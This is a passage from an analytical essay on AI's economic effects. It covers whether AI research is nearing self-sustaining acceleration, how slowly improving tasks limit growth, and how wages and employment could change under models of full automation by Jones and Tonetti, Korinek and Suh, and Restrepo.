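Even a real doubling could be a single step up to a faster but constant rate. To estimate how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite their acceleration condition as

$$r \times e \times k > 1$$

- $r$ is the return to research, meaning the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. In their data, efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set $r$ to 1.
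- $k$ is the number of index points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. They use 6.5, which means that a tenfold rise adds about 15 points.
- $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort that one more index point brings. They have almost no direct evidence about it.

With the first two values, the condition holds if $e$ is greater than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. On these figures, gaining one index point takes roughly 15 per cent more efficiency, which in turn takes roughly 15 per cent more research effort. If one point raises research effort by more than that, it leads to more than one further point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than 15 per cent.

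To check whether the real figure is close to that, Cunningham and colleagues look back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

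The 9 per cent figure is probably too high. It relies on the March poll, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely to be an overestimate and which was about Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. It also treats researchers' output as the whole of research effort. If people and computing power matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, quadrupling researchers' output only doubles research effort, and each point adds a little over 4 per cent.

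The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 3x to 10x. The table shows how the threshold changes. The last row is a hypothetical case in which research effort has started to grow much faster, which OpenAI's rapidly rising use of agents suggests may have happened.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research ($r$) | Threshold per index point |
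|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3 times | 10 times | 0.5 | 32% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a gain of 9 per cent a point is already enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but 4 per cent is not. The value of 6.5 is less of a guess, because it comes from comparing many models' scores with the computing power used to train them. But it assumes that a better method helps as much as a matching increase in computing power. That may not hold if better methods help most in very large training runs.

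An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think each point now adds more than it used to, just as the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the gain for Anthropic's researchers really did rise from four times in March 2026 to twelve times in early November. At the index's earlier pace, the models would have gained about nine points in that time, and each point would have added about 13 per cent. At twice that pace, each point would have added about 6 per cent. The fourfold and twelvefold gains come from informal self-reports and again count only people's output, so they suggest that AI could be close to the threshold but cannot show that it has crossed it.

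### Whether computing power holds research back

If extra researchers, human or artificial, are of little use without more chips for experiments, $e$ will fall as AI takes over more of the work. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and similar work, and the rest for the final training of its models. Whitfill and Wu studied how AI companies changed their mix of labour and computing power as relative prices changed, but their results were inconclusive. In one version of their analysis, labour could replace computing power quite easily. In another, which allowed for experiments getting larger as models grew, the two had to increase together.

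Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could find out directly by randomly varying how much labour and computing power research teams get. Since this would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. No company has published such results.

METR's study of Anthropic offers some indirect evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But the world's stock of AI chips has been growing by about 3.3 times a year, and a company that keeps getting more chips might not notice a shortage that would slow it down if its supply stopped growing. Self-sustaining acceleration, by definition, has to continue without that growth.

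### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) gives forecasts of the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put it at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 8 per cent. METR defined progress as growth in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods, but the paper notes signs that some participants understood the question differently.

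The forecasts now look somewhat low. The capabilities index has risen by roughly the same amount with each doubling of effective compute, so scores that climb 1.9 times as fast imply that effective compute is growing about 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic seems to have moved nearly halfway from the old rate to a threefold acceleration within about fifteen months of the forecasts. But the estimate for all developers is only 1.4, and Google DeepMind saw no significant change. Even a threefold acceleration would not show that AI was responsible, since companies can also raise effective compute by buying more chips.

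## Tasks that stay slow: the bottleneck objection

Even if AI research keeps speeding up, economic growth might not, because output depends on many different tasks and some of them may hardly improve. A *weak link* is one of these slowly improving tasks, which limits the gain from improving the others. In 1986, cold weather at launch made a rubber seal on the space shuttle Challenger brittle, and the shuttle exploded, however well its other parts worked. The economist Michael Kremer later named a theory of production after such seals, called O-rings.

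This objection applies to all three mechanisms above. Copied AI workers can't speed up tasks that only people can do, and AI that improves AI may have to wait for chips. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by the economist Benjamin Jones, according to which the steps in research that are hard to improve limit what AI can add. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* quotes an earlier version of the objection from Aghion, Jones and Jones, who say growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

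Much of the disagreement about AI and growth may come down to how much bottlenecks matter. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of how fast they expect AI to progress.

### What an unlimited task adds to output

Jones and Tonetti describe weak links with this production function:

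$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

- $Y$ is total output.
- $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that people or machines do.
- $\alpha_i$ is the weight of task $i$. In the example below, the weights add up to 1.
- $\sigma$ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If a task becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the others, firms use about $\sigma$ per cent more of it relative to the others.

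Jones and Tonetti assume that $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1. If it were 0, tasks would be like the links of a chain, and strengthening all but one would add nothing. If it were 1 or more, an unlimited amount of any one task would make output infinite.

The arithmetic is simplest when $\sigma$ is 0.5, because both exponents become −1:

$$Y = \frac{1}{\sum_i \alpha_i / Y_i}$$

Suppose every $Y_i$ starts at 1. Output is then also 1, and each task's weight equals its share of output. If machines can do an unlimited amount of a task, its term $\alpha_i/Y_i$ falls to zero, and output rises to 1/(1 − its share). Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output, so unlimited software would add only about 2 per cent. Output would double if the unlimited tasks initially made up half of it, and rise tenfold if they made up nine tenths. Similarly, if half of a two-hour trip became instantaneous,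 the trip would still take an hour.

For other values of $\sigma$, the gain is 1/(1 − share) raised to the power $\sigma/(1-\sigma)$.

| Share of output made unlimited | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.02 times | 1.01 times | 1.005 times |
| 33% (a guess at all cognitive work) | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
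| 90% | 10 times | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 7.2 times | 3.2 times |

Jones and Tonetti used 0.3 in March 2026. Peter McCluskey, a critic who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, says a later version uses 0.2. Jones's published article seems to use 0.2 too, since Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a 19 per cent gain from automating half of all inputs.

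These figures leave out the gains from workers moving from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If labour were the only input and displaced workers could do the remaining tasks equally well, the gains in the column for 0.5 would be squared. Automating half of all tasks would then raise output fourfold, and automating nine tenths would raise it a hundredfold, the same jump that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated under middling assumptions. Displaced workers can't all become electricians or nurses, so the likely gain lies somewhere between the original figures and the squared ones.

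### Why the gains come late

With $\sigma$ at 0.5, automating the first half of all tasks doubles output. Going from 90 to 95 per cent also doubles it, as does going from 95 to 97.5. Most of the gain therefore comes from the last few tasks.

Whether growth speeds up depends on how quickly machines take over those tasks. The table compares two hypothetical economies, both with $\sigma$ at 0.5. Each year, the first automates 2 per cent of its original tasks, while the second automates 2 per cent of the tasks people still do.

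| Year | Output, automating 2% of the original tasks a year | Output, automating 2% of the remaining tasks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 times | 1.2 times |
| 25 | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 40 | 5 times | 2.2 times |
| 45 | 10 times | 2.5 times |
| 49 | 50 times | 2.7 times |

In the first economy, growth starts at 2 per cent a year and passes 20 per cent after 45 years. In the second, growth stays at 2 per cent forever, because each year's automation covers fewer tasks than the last. American history looks more like the second. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over roughly 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year since 1950. People who expect explosive growth therefore need to explain why AI would change this pattern.

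### Automation without faster growth

Jones and Tonetti find that automating a task adds almost nothing to productivity at first, because a firm replaces workers with a machine as soon as the machine becomes slightly cheaper. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. In American private business since 1950, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs.

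That advantage raises overall productivity only in proportion to capital's share of income, which has averaged 35 per cent, so it adds about 1.3 points a year (3.6 × 0.35). All other sources together, including people getting better at their tasks, contributed about −0.1 points, which leaves the measured productivity growth of 1.2 per cent a year.

Growth stayed steady because two effects on capital's share roughly offset each other. When machines improve, the tasks they do become cheap and take a smaller share of spending, so further improvements matter less. Machines' share rises again when they take over new tasks. Between 1950 and 2000, the proportion of tasks done by machines rose from 33 to 72 per cent, while capital's share of income barely changed, from 35 to 33 per cent, though it had risen to 42 per cent by 2023. Without new automation after 1950, capital's share would have fallen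 almost to zero, and productivity growth would have been at least 87 per cent lower.

The automation rates that Jones and Tonetti got from ChatGPT are the weakest part of this accounting. If the true rates were half as high, the minimum advantage of machines would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the data would no longer show that automation drove growth.

### Simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which new ideas improve machines, and machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which leads to more ideas. One version continues the historical pattern. In the other, machines everywhere improve as they did in the computer industry, where their advantage over people grew by 9.5 points a year.

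In the March version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if the historical pattern continues. Income per person in 2060 is then 13 per cent above the old trend, down from 19 per cent in the January version. In the fast scenario, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income in the equations then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

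In May, Jones presented somewhat higher figures. Growth rises to 2.3, 2.6 and then 3.0 per cent if the historical pattern continues, and to 4.7, 7.3 and then 13.0 per cent in the fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere". According to McCluskey, growth would reach 13 per cent in 2040. That rate is more than six times the historical average, so even in this model, growth could break sharply from the historical pattern within fifteen years if machines improve fast enough.

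Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people always have to do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve and well below today's growth rate. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. If the historical pattern continues, these two futures look the same for about 75 years, so economists could not tell from the next few decades of growth figures which one was coming.

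There is also an intermediate case, in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, growth then accelerates without limit if

$$\frac{0.5 + 1.43\,x}{3} > 1$$

where $x$ is the percentage of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. The threshold is 1.75 per cent. The historical rate they use is 1.7, and the rate for computers is about 4. The historical economy is therefore so close to the threshold that a small error in ChatGPT's answers could put it on either side. Crossing it narrowly would make little difference for decades, however, because growth would speed up very slowly at first.

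Jones considers the slow path uncertain. In the original abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he grants that "this time" may be different, because automating intelligence could have broader effects than electricity or semiconductors did. In an interview published by McDowell (2026), he said that extending the 2 per cent line had been a very good guide to the next thirty years, but added, "I no longer think that's the case".

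Jones also warns that weak links delay benefits without delaying harm. Strengthening a chain requires work on every weak link, but breaking any one link ruins it. An AI system that could only hack computers might do little for growth and still shut down a power grid. The slow pace of change in the simulations at first reassured Jones about dangerous AI, but because of this asymmetry it no longer does.

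### How fast the last tasks could go

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that seem likely to need people for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. McCluskey, writing in Bayesian Investor, thinks machines will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. McCluskey expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because of robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person, expected around 2030.

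McCluskey is right that we can learn little about general-purpose AI from the historical data, since Jones and Tonetti's series end between 2017 and 2023. A system that can apply what it learns on one task to the next might be able to do the many hard-to-automate tasks that single-purpose machines left to people. But McCluskey relies mainly on rapid progress on cognitive tests, and largely assumes that it will extend to physical work. Jones points out that people still thread the wiring through car bodies in otherwise highly automated factories, and that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years since a famous race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

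McCluskey also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. This holds in Jones and Tonetti's model, where only people can be weak links. If machines did every task, companies could expand all the tasks together by building more machines, so no task would have to stand in for another. But McCluskey expects energy to limit growth after 2030. Energy would then be the slow input, and the elasticity would matter again.

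Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests several changes to the model, including adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment. This would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people at any task they can do more cheaply, and output already buys more machines. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do the tasks that machines can't yet do, so the effect still depends on how fast those tasks are automated.

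Coey's point about the direction of research is stronger. In the model, a new idea improves machines at all tasks in fixed proportions. Real companies would instead aim at the bottleneck, because if nine tenths of tasks became unlimited and therefore free, the remaining tenth would receive all spending, ten times its original share. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a model with a similar result. When tasks substitute poorly for one another, investment favours those with little data to learn from, and automation keeps spreading.

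However, a large reward does not guarantee a solution. The Gradient notes that services that are hard to make more efficient have taken a growing share of income, and that construction has also been hard to improve. Companies could already have made a fortune by solving these problems, but they mostly haven't. AI could succeed where they failed, but the size of the reward is not evidence that it will.

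Coey adds that the model has only one stock of ideas, so AI can't improve faster than everything else, and that AI might make research itself more productive. Davidson and colleagues' model of linked fields removes the first restriction, and growth can explode in it. But growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's fast version. The main disagreement is about how fast automation will happen, which no growth model can settle.

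### Finding ways round a task

Engineers can sometimes redesign a product to eliminate a difficult task instead of teaching a machine to do it. For example, a car's wiring could come in rigid pieces that a robot can snap together. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks but allow for new ways of doing each one, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and plough and then a tractor. In their terms, the redesigned car makes machines better at wiring. Millions of AI engineers looking for such changes could therefore matter a great deal, even if robots' hands improved slowly.

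It is harder to know whether past values of $\sigma$ would still hold. Jones and Tonetti rely partly on studies of how easily firms replace labour with machines. Most of the estimates lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they should be higher than $\sigma$ because they include the gains from switching whole tasks to machines. Further evidence comes from computers, whose share of income fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, that share should have risen as computing became cheap.

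*Comment on Barnett (2025)* explains why evidence from small changes is a poor guide to large ones. The forecast it criticises is based on a thousandfold increase in remote workers. Output would rise 300-fold if the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work were 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold if it were 0.5. Even if the elasticity is high today, it could fall quickly as remote work becomes abundant. For instance, a company can replace some site visits with video calls, but it still needs someone on site to repair the roof.

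The same doubt applies to low estimates, which also come from economies where machines could do only some tasks. Evidence from computers is more useful because the change was so large, but people still had to decide what to compute. The elasticity between tasks would matter enormously if machines could do all but a few tasks, but hardly at all if they could do every one.

### Physical, human and legal bottlenecks

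Jones accepts that land and natural resources, as well as people, could be weak links. Some physical limits are permanent, since nobody can enlarge the Earth or make a ten-year effect appear in one year. Others can be overcome with time by building power stations, opening mines, and using better designs to get more out of each hectare or tonne. A physical limit is most likely to be permanent when neither design nor construction can replace the scarce thing.

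Some tasks remain human bottlenecks because machines lack the skill to do them, and others because people prefer a human. The lack of skill is probably temporary, although it could last for decades. Nurses and electricians work with physical brains and hands, so a machine that does the same work is possible in principle. Benjamin Jones disagrees. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, he argues from the history of innovation that automation always creates bottlenecks that only people can resolve. But every machine in that history lacked most human abilities, so we can't infer from it what would happen with a machine that had them all.

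A preference for human work could remain a bottleneck for much longer. A phone can beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, yet more people than ever watch human players. Better machines can't remove this bottleneck, because the audience wants to see a human play. The usual reply is that people spend too little on human-made goods for this to matter, but that share of spending could grow as other things became cheaper. Still, other production doesn't depend on human performances, so it could grow explosively even if slow growth in those performances held down the official figure for total output.

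A permanent bottleneck can also leave a lot of room for growth. If 3 per cent of tasks always needed people and $\sigma$ were 0.5, unlimited output from the other tasks would raise total output about 33-fold, roughly twice the rise in American income per person from 1870 to 2014. If $\sigma$ were 0.2, total output could reach only 2.4 times today's level.

Legal bottlenecks arise when a machine could do a task but the law requires a person, for example to sign a prescription or judge a trial. Slow adoption by organisations can have a similar effect without any law. Parliaments can repeal such rules at any time, and the more capable machines become, the more output each rule prevents. A country that dropped its rules early could grow faster than its neighbours and put pressure on them to follow. But voters may want some of these rules for reasons other than efficiency, and a requirement that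 judges and legislators be human could last as long as people had the power to enforce it.

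## Will new jobs appear if machines can do every task?

The tasks that machines can't do hold back growth, but they also keep people in paid work. Technology has eliminated many tasks and some whole occupations, such as lift operator, but never work in general. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the largest example. About 250 years ago, 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms. The figure is now in the low single digits, and nearly everyone who was no longer needed on farms found other work.

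This record covers employment as a whole over decades, and many displaced workers never found a job as good as the one they lost. It also covers real wages and labour's share of income, which have mostly moved together with employment but need not. Employment is the number of people in paid work, the real wage is what an hour of work can buy, and labour's share is the part of national income that goes to workers instead of to the owners of machines and land. If output rose tenfold while real wages doubled and everyone kept working, workers would be richer, but their share of income would have fallen by four fifths.

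### Where the new jobs came from

The best evidence on new jobs comes from the lists of job titles that US Census Bureau staff use to classify the occupations people report. The lists contain about 30,000 titles, and the bureau adds one when its staff keep meeting a job that fits no existing entry. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares successive editions, in which "airplane designer" appeared in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. The paper estimates that roughly 60 per cent of Americans working in 2018 had jobs with titles added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent among production workers.

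The estimate is approximate because the bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that the share of new jobs in each occupation matches its share of new titles. Many new titles describe an old activity that has grown or become more specialised. Restaurants, for example, employed wine experts long before 2010. Other titles, such as "tattooer" and "conference planner", probably owe more to changing tastes and higher incomes than to any invention. The 60 per cent figure therefore measures how much work has changed, and includes many jobs that technology did not create.

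Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of each occupation to find out how technology contributed to new job titles. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers performed, as a 1976 patent for a mail-processing machine did, and as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produced. For example, a 1999 method for strengthening fingernails gave nail technicians another service to sell. New job titles appeared in occupations with many augmentation patents. Automation patents led to no new titles, and employment fell in the occupations exposed to them. The results held when the team used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to separate cause from effect.

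These findings suggest that automation mostly destroyed jobs, while other inventions and rising demand created them, although people often say that automation creates as many jobs as it destroys. The effect on workers therefore depended on the balance between these forces, which seems to have become less favourable to them. Automation has reduced demand for labour more since 1980 than before, and augmentation has not strengthened to match, though Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too coarse to settle this. Many new jobs before 1980 were middle-paid factory and office jobs, but since then most have been in highly paid professions or, for people without a degree, in low-paid services.

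### Why people stayed employed

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains the record in terms of tasks. A machine that takes over a task displaces the people who did it. But it also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more of the tasks that people still do. New tasks also appear in which people do better than machines, and these bring labour back into production. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

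Cheaper production can sometimes save an occupation by itself. If machines do 90 per cent of a job, the same workers can produce ten times as much by doing the rest, and all of them keep their jobs if customers buy ten times as much. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that using something more efficiently can increase the total amount used. Farm jobs were lost because people did not eat ten times as much food. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports a persistent shortage of radiologists, even though their American professional body lists more than 500 approved AI products for medical imaging. But part of the shortage comes from an ageing population, so it doesn't show that AI raised the demand for radiologists.

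Where demand did not grow enough, displaced workers depended on new tasks elsewhere. Farm workers could move into factories because tractors could not do factory work. Nothing guarantees that enough new tasks will appear. Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment in the three decades before their study to slower productivity growth, weaker creation of new tasks and faster displacement, especially in manufacturing. Autor and colleagues used patents and job titles, and both groups found that the balance between displacement and new tasks had worsened well before modern AI.

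### An AI that can do the new tasks too

The historical record depends on people having an advantage in whatever tasks come next. The argument that AI will remove this advantage has five steps:

1. Work survived earlier automation because new tasks appeared in which people did better than machines.
2. People did better because each machine matched only a few human abilities.
3. AI that can do everything people can do would match all of them, including the abilities needed for tasks that nobody has invented yet.
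4. Employers could therefore give new tasks to machines from the start.
5. New tasks would then no longer bring people back into production.

Nobody knows what future jobs will involve, but step 3 can still hold if, as Korinek and Suh (2024) argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, new jobs combine old abilities in new ways. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task people can. Their example of a new job is "prompt engineering", the work of writing instructions for AI systems. It consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI. A machine that could do each of these things and keep track of the overall plan could do the new job as soon as it appeared.

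Step 4 is weaker, because a machine that can do a task may still cost more than a person. The argument assumes that AI will do new tasks more cheaply than people at the same quality, since employers won't use it otherwise. It also assumes that customers don't insist on a person and that the law doesn't require one.

Amodei accepts that workers have always recovered from new technology, but in January 2026 he gave several reasons why he doesn't expect the same with AI. The most important is the breadth of work AI can do. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar abilities, so someone who lost a job in one field could once have moved to another, but AI may take over all three together. AI companies also work on the tasks that automation used to leave for people. When a model does something badly, developers collect examples and train the next model on them, often within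 months.

Amodei adds that progress is very fast and that AI seems to be advancing from lower to higher levels of ability, so it first displaces the people with the weakest skills, who may find retraining hardest. These points mostly concern who loses out and how painful the change is. Amodei says that speed alone would not stop employment from recovering eventually. Breadth and gap-filling threaten the recovery because they would leave displaced workers with no better jobs to move to.

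In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That period has not ended, and he agrees that AI was probably not displacing jobs on this scale when he made the prediction. According to Fortune (2026), by May 2026 he was also citing the Jevons paradox, while warning that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies. The paradox is compatible with his January argument as long as people still have a tenth of the job to do, but it is no longer reassuring if AI learns to do that tenth too.

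Economists now take this possibility more seriously. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) describes a July open letter signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. The four-sentence letter lists large-scale job displacement among the risks of AI and major gains in living standards as a possible benefit, but doesn't estimate how likely either is.

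### The horse comparison

In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that machines might replace human workers as they had replaced horses. Railways took over long journeys in the nineteenth century, but the number of horses kept rising because people needed them to carry goods to and from the stations. A horse breeder in 1900 could have cited decades of evidence that engines increased demand for horses. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over the short journeys and the ploughing. People still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that there are far fewer than before the car.

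An owner would keep a horse only if its work was worth more than its feed and stabling. Once an engine could do the same work more cheaply, the value of a horse's work fell below the cost of keeping it, even though horses could pull as well as before. No economic law prevents human wages from falling below the cost of living in the same way.

The comparison with horses is a reason to worry about wages, but a poor guide to how people would live. Horses had few useful abilities besides pulling and carrying. People have always had many others to fall back on, though these would no longer protect them if AI matched them all. When horses lost their jobs, their owners stopped breeding them. People who lost theirs could still live well on income from property or the state, because people, unlike horses, can own machines, vote and tax.

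### Comparative advantage with numbers

Economists' standard objection to the horse comparison is the principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo. It holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or make 10 repairs, while a person can write one report or make one repair. If one machine and ten people all split an hour equally between the two tasks, they produce 55 reports and 10 repairs. If the machine only writes and the people only repair, they produce 100 reports and 10 repairs. Leaving the repairs to people increases output even though the machine is ten times faster at them, because the machine could write ten reports in the time it takes to make one repair.

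This result depends on machines being scarce. If companies build many more of them, reports become plentiful while ten people still make only ten repairs an hour. Eventually it becomes profitable to use machines for repairs too. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) uses this reasoning to explain why comparative advantage would not reserve any essential work for people. An economy can keep growing only if the output of all its essential tasks grows together, and the supply of human workers can't keep up.

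Once machines also do repairs, an hour of human work saves a tenth of a machine-hour, so no employer will pay more for it than a tenth of a machine-hour costs. The table applies this limit to someone who works 2,000 hours a year and needs $8,000 for housing, food and energy.

| Price of a machine-hour | Highest hourly wage | Highest yearly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | $20,000 |
| $40 | $4 | $8,000 |
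| $10 | $1 | $2,000 |

Everyone could have a job in all three cases, but in the last one a full-time worker could pay for only a quarter of what they need. Reports and repairs would get cheaper along with machines, and an hour's wage would always buy one repair or ten reports. If housing, food and energy became cheaper at the same rate, the worker could live as before. But they depend on land and power, which machines also need, so their prices might fall much less or even rise.

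Even the guarantee of a job disappears if hiring people takes up machine time. In the example, an hour of human repairs saves six minutes of machine time. If a machine has to spend seven minutes explaining and checking the work, hiring the person loses a minute. If the machine were a thousand times as productive as a person at the person's best task, explaining and checking an hour's work would have to take less than 3.6 seconds. Amodei argues more generally that tiny transaction costs could make people not worth hiring.

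Supporters of the argument from comparative advantage sometimes claim less than critics assume. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith writes that good jobs for everyone are possible however capable AI becomes, but denies having called them certain. *Why I’m worried about job loss* objects that comparative advantage shows only that human work keeps some value in some arrangement, and implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. The numbers above support that objection. Smith's hopeful outcome depends mainly on how scarce computing power remains and what else machines compete for.

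### Wages on the way to full automation

Korinek and Suh model the path to full automation using a production function like the one for weak links. In their model, people can do every task and machines can do a growing share of them. The table applies their equations to an economy with ten units of machines for every unit of labour and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. A machine and a person are equally good at any task the machine can do. Output and wages both start at 1.

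| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Everyone works in every row because the model lets wages fall until employers want to hire everybody. In a real economy, many people would stop working once pay fell below a minimum wage, state benefits or the cost of getting to work, so some of the effect would be unemployment rather than lower wages.

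Wages rise at first because people can concentrate on the scarce tasks that machines can't do. Once machines can do more than about 70 per cent of tasks, too many people are competing for too few tasks. At 91 per cent, wages have fallen to what a machine earns, and some people go back to working alongside machines on automated tasks. Wages turn down more abruptly when tasks substitute less easily for one another. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, Korinek and Suh find that wages keep climbing until machines can do more than 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent. Decades of rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

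The table holds the number of machines fixed. If people save and build more of them, labour stays scarce for longer and wages rise further, so the outcome depends on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate several versions of this race:

- If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, wages and output both grow at about the historical rate indefinitely.
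- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. Output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year.
- If this takes five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail of difficult ones remains, wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

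A collapse in wages could therefore be temporary, but it might be impossible to tell whether it is for several years. Korinek and Suh also show that workers fare worse when natural resources are scarce. If minerals or land account for a tenth of production, wages in the first of these scenarios peak after about ten years, even though people never run out of tasks. Faster research helps workers, because better technology raises the value of everything they produce.

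Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, reaches a seemingly more optimistic conclusion. In his model, AI can do all work, but doing it uses computing power. Wages settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, so they stay above zero but stop rising with output. Total wages are no lower than in an economy without AI. If they were lower, workers could move to a separate zone, produce everything as they did before, and be better off.

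The two models conflict less than they seem to. Restrepo compares the final wage with the wage in an economy without computing power, while Korinek and Suh measure the fall from a peak that workers reached with the help of machines. The table above shows both comparisons, since the last wage equals the first but is far below the highest. Restrepo also finds that a group's pay drops when AI takes over the last task that only that group could do. People today already work with machines, and in a separate zone they would have to compete with AI companies for equipment, land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if such resources are limited, although he expects AI to expand their supply. His result therefore doesn't rule out a large fall from today's wages.

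In these models, labour's share of income would become very small if machines kept multiplying. Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of when. He cites estimates of $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ calculations a second for a human brain and about $10^{21}$ for all the world's computers. Eight billion brains would then have between 8,000 and 8 million times today's computing capacity. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income can be no higher than the brains' share of all human and machine computing. That limit starts close to 100 per cent and falls to half when computers match the brains' total. If computing capacity grew 3.3 times a year, like the recent stock of AI chips, this would take between seven and fourteen years. The shorter time follows from the lowest estimate for the brain, which Erdil and Besiroglu also use. After that, a tenfold increase in computing capacity would cut the limit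 to about 9 per cent, and another to about 1 per cent. The calculation assumes that AI can already do all work, and it leaves out income from land and ordinary machines.

Most income would then go to whoever owned the computers. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns.

How abruptly wages change depends on whether AI is limited by computing power or by methods. If computing power is the limit, Restrepo finds that companies automate the cheapest tasks first and workers move gradually into others, while total wages rise. If methods are the limit, each new method can replace a whole group of workers as soon as it appears, and workers not yet replaced earn unusually high wages.

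### Work that people might keep

Some people may keep their jobs because customers want a human. Amodei doubts this would be enough for nearly everyone, and notes that many people already find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist. Restrepo argues that a sufficiently good service would outweigh the lack of a human touch, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better doctor because it was a machine.

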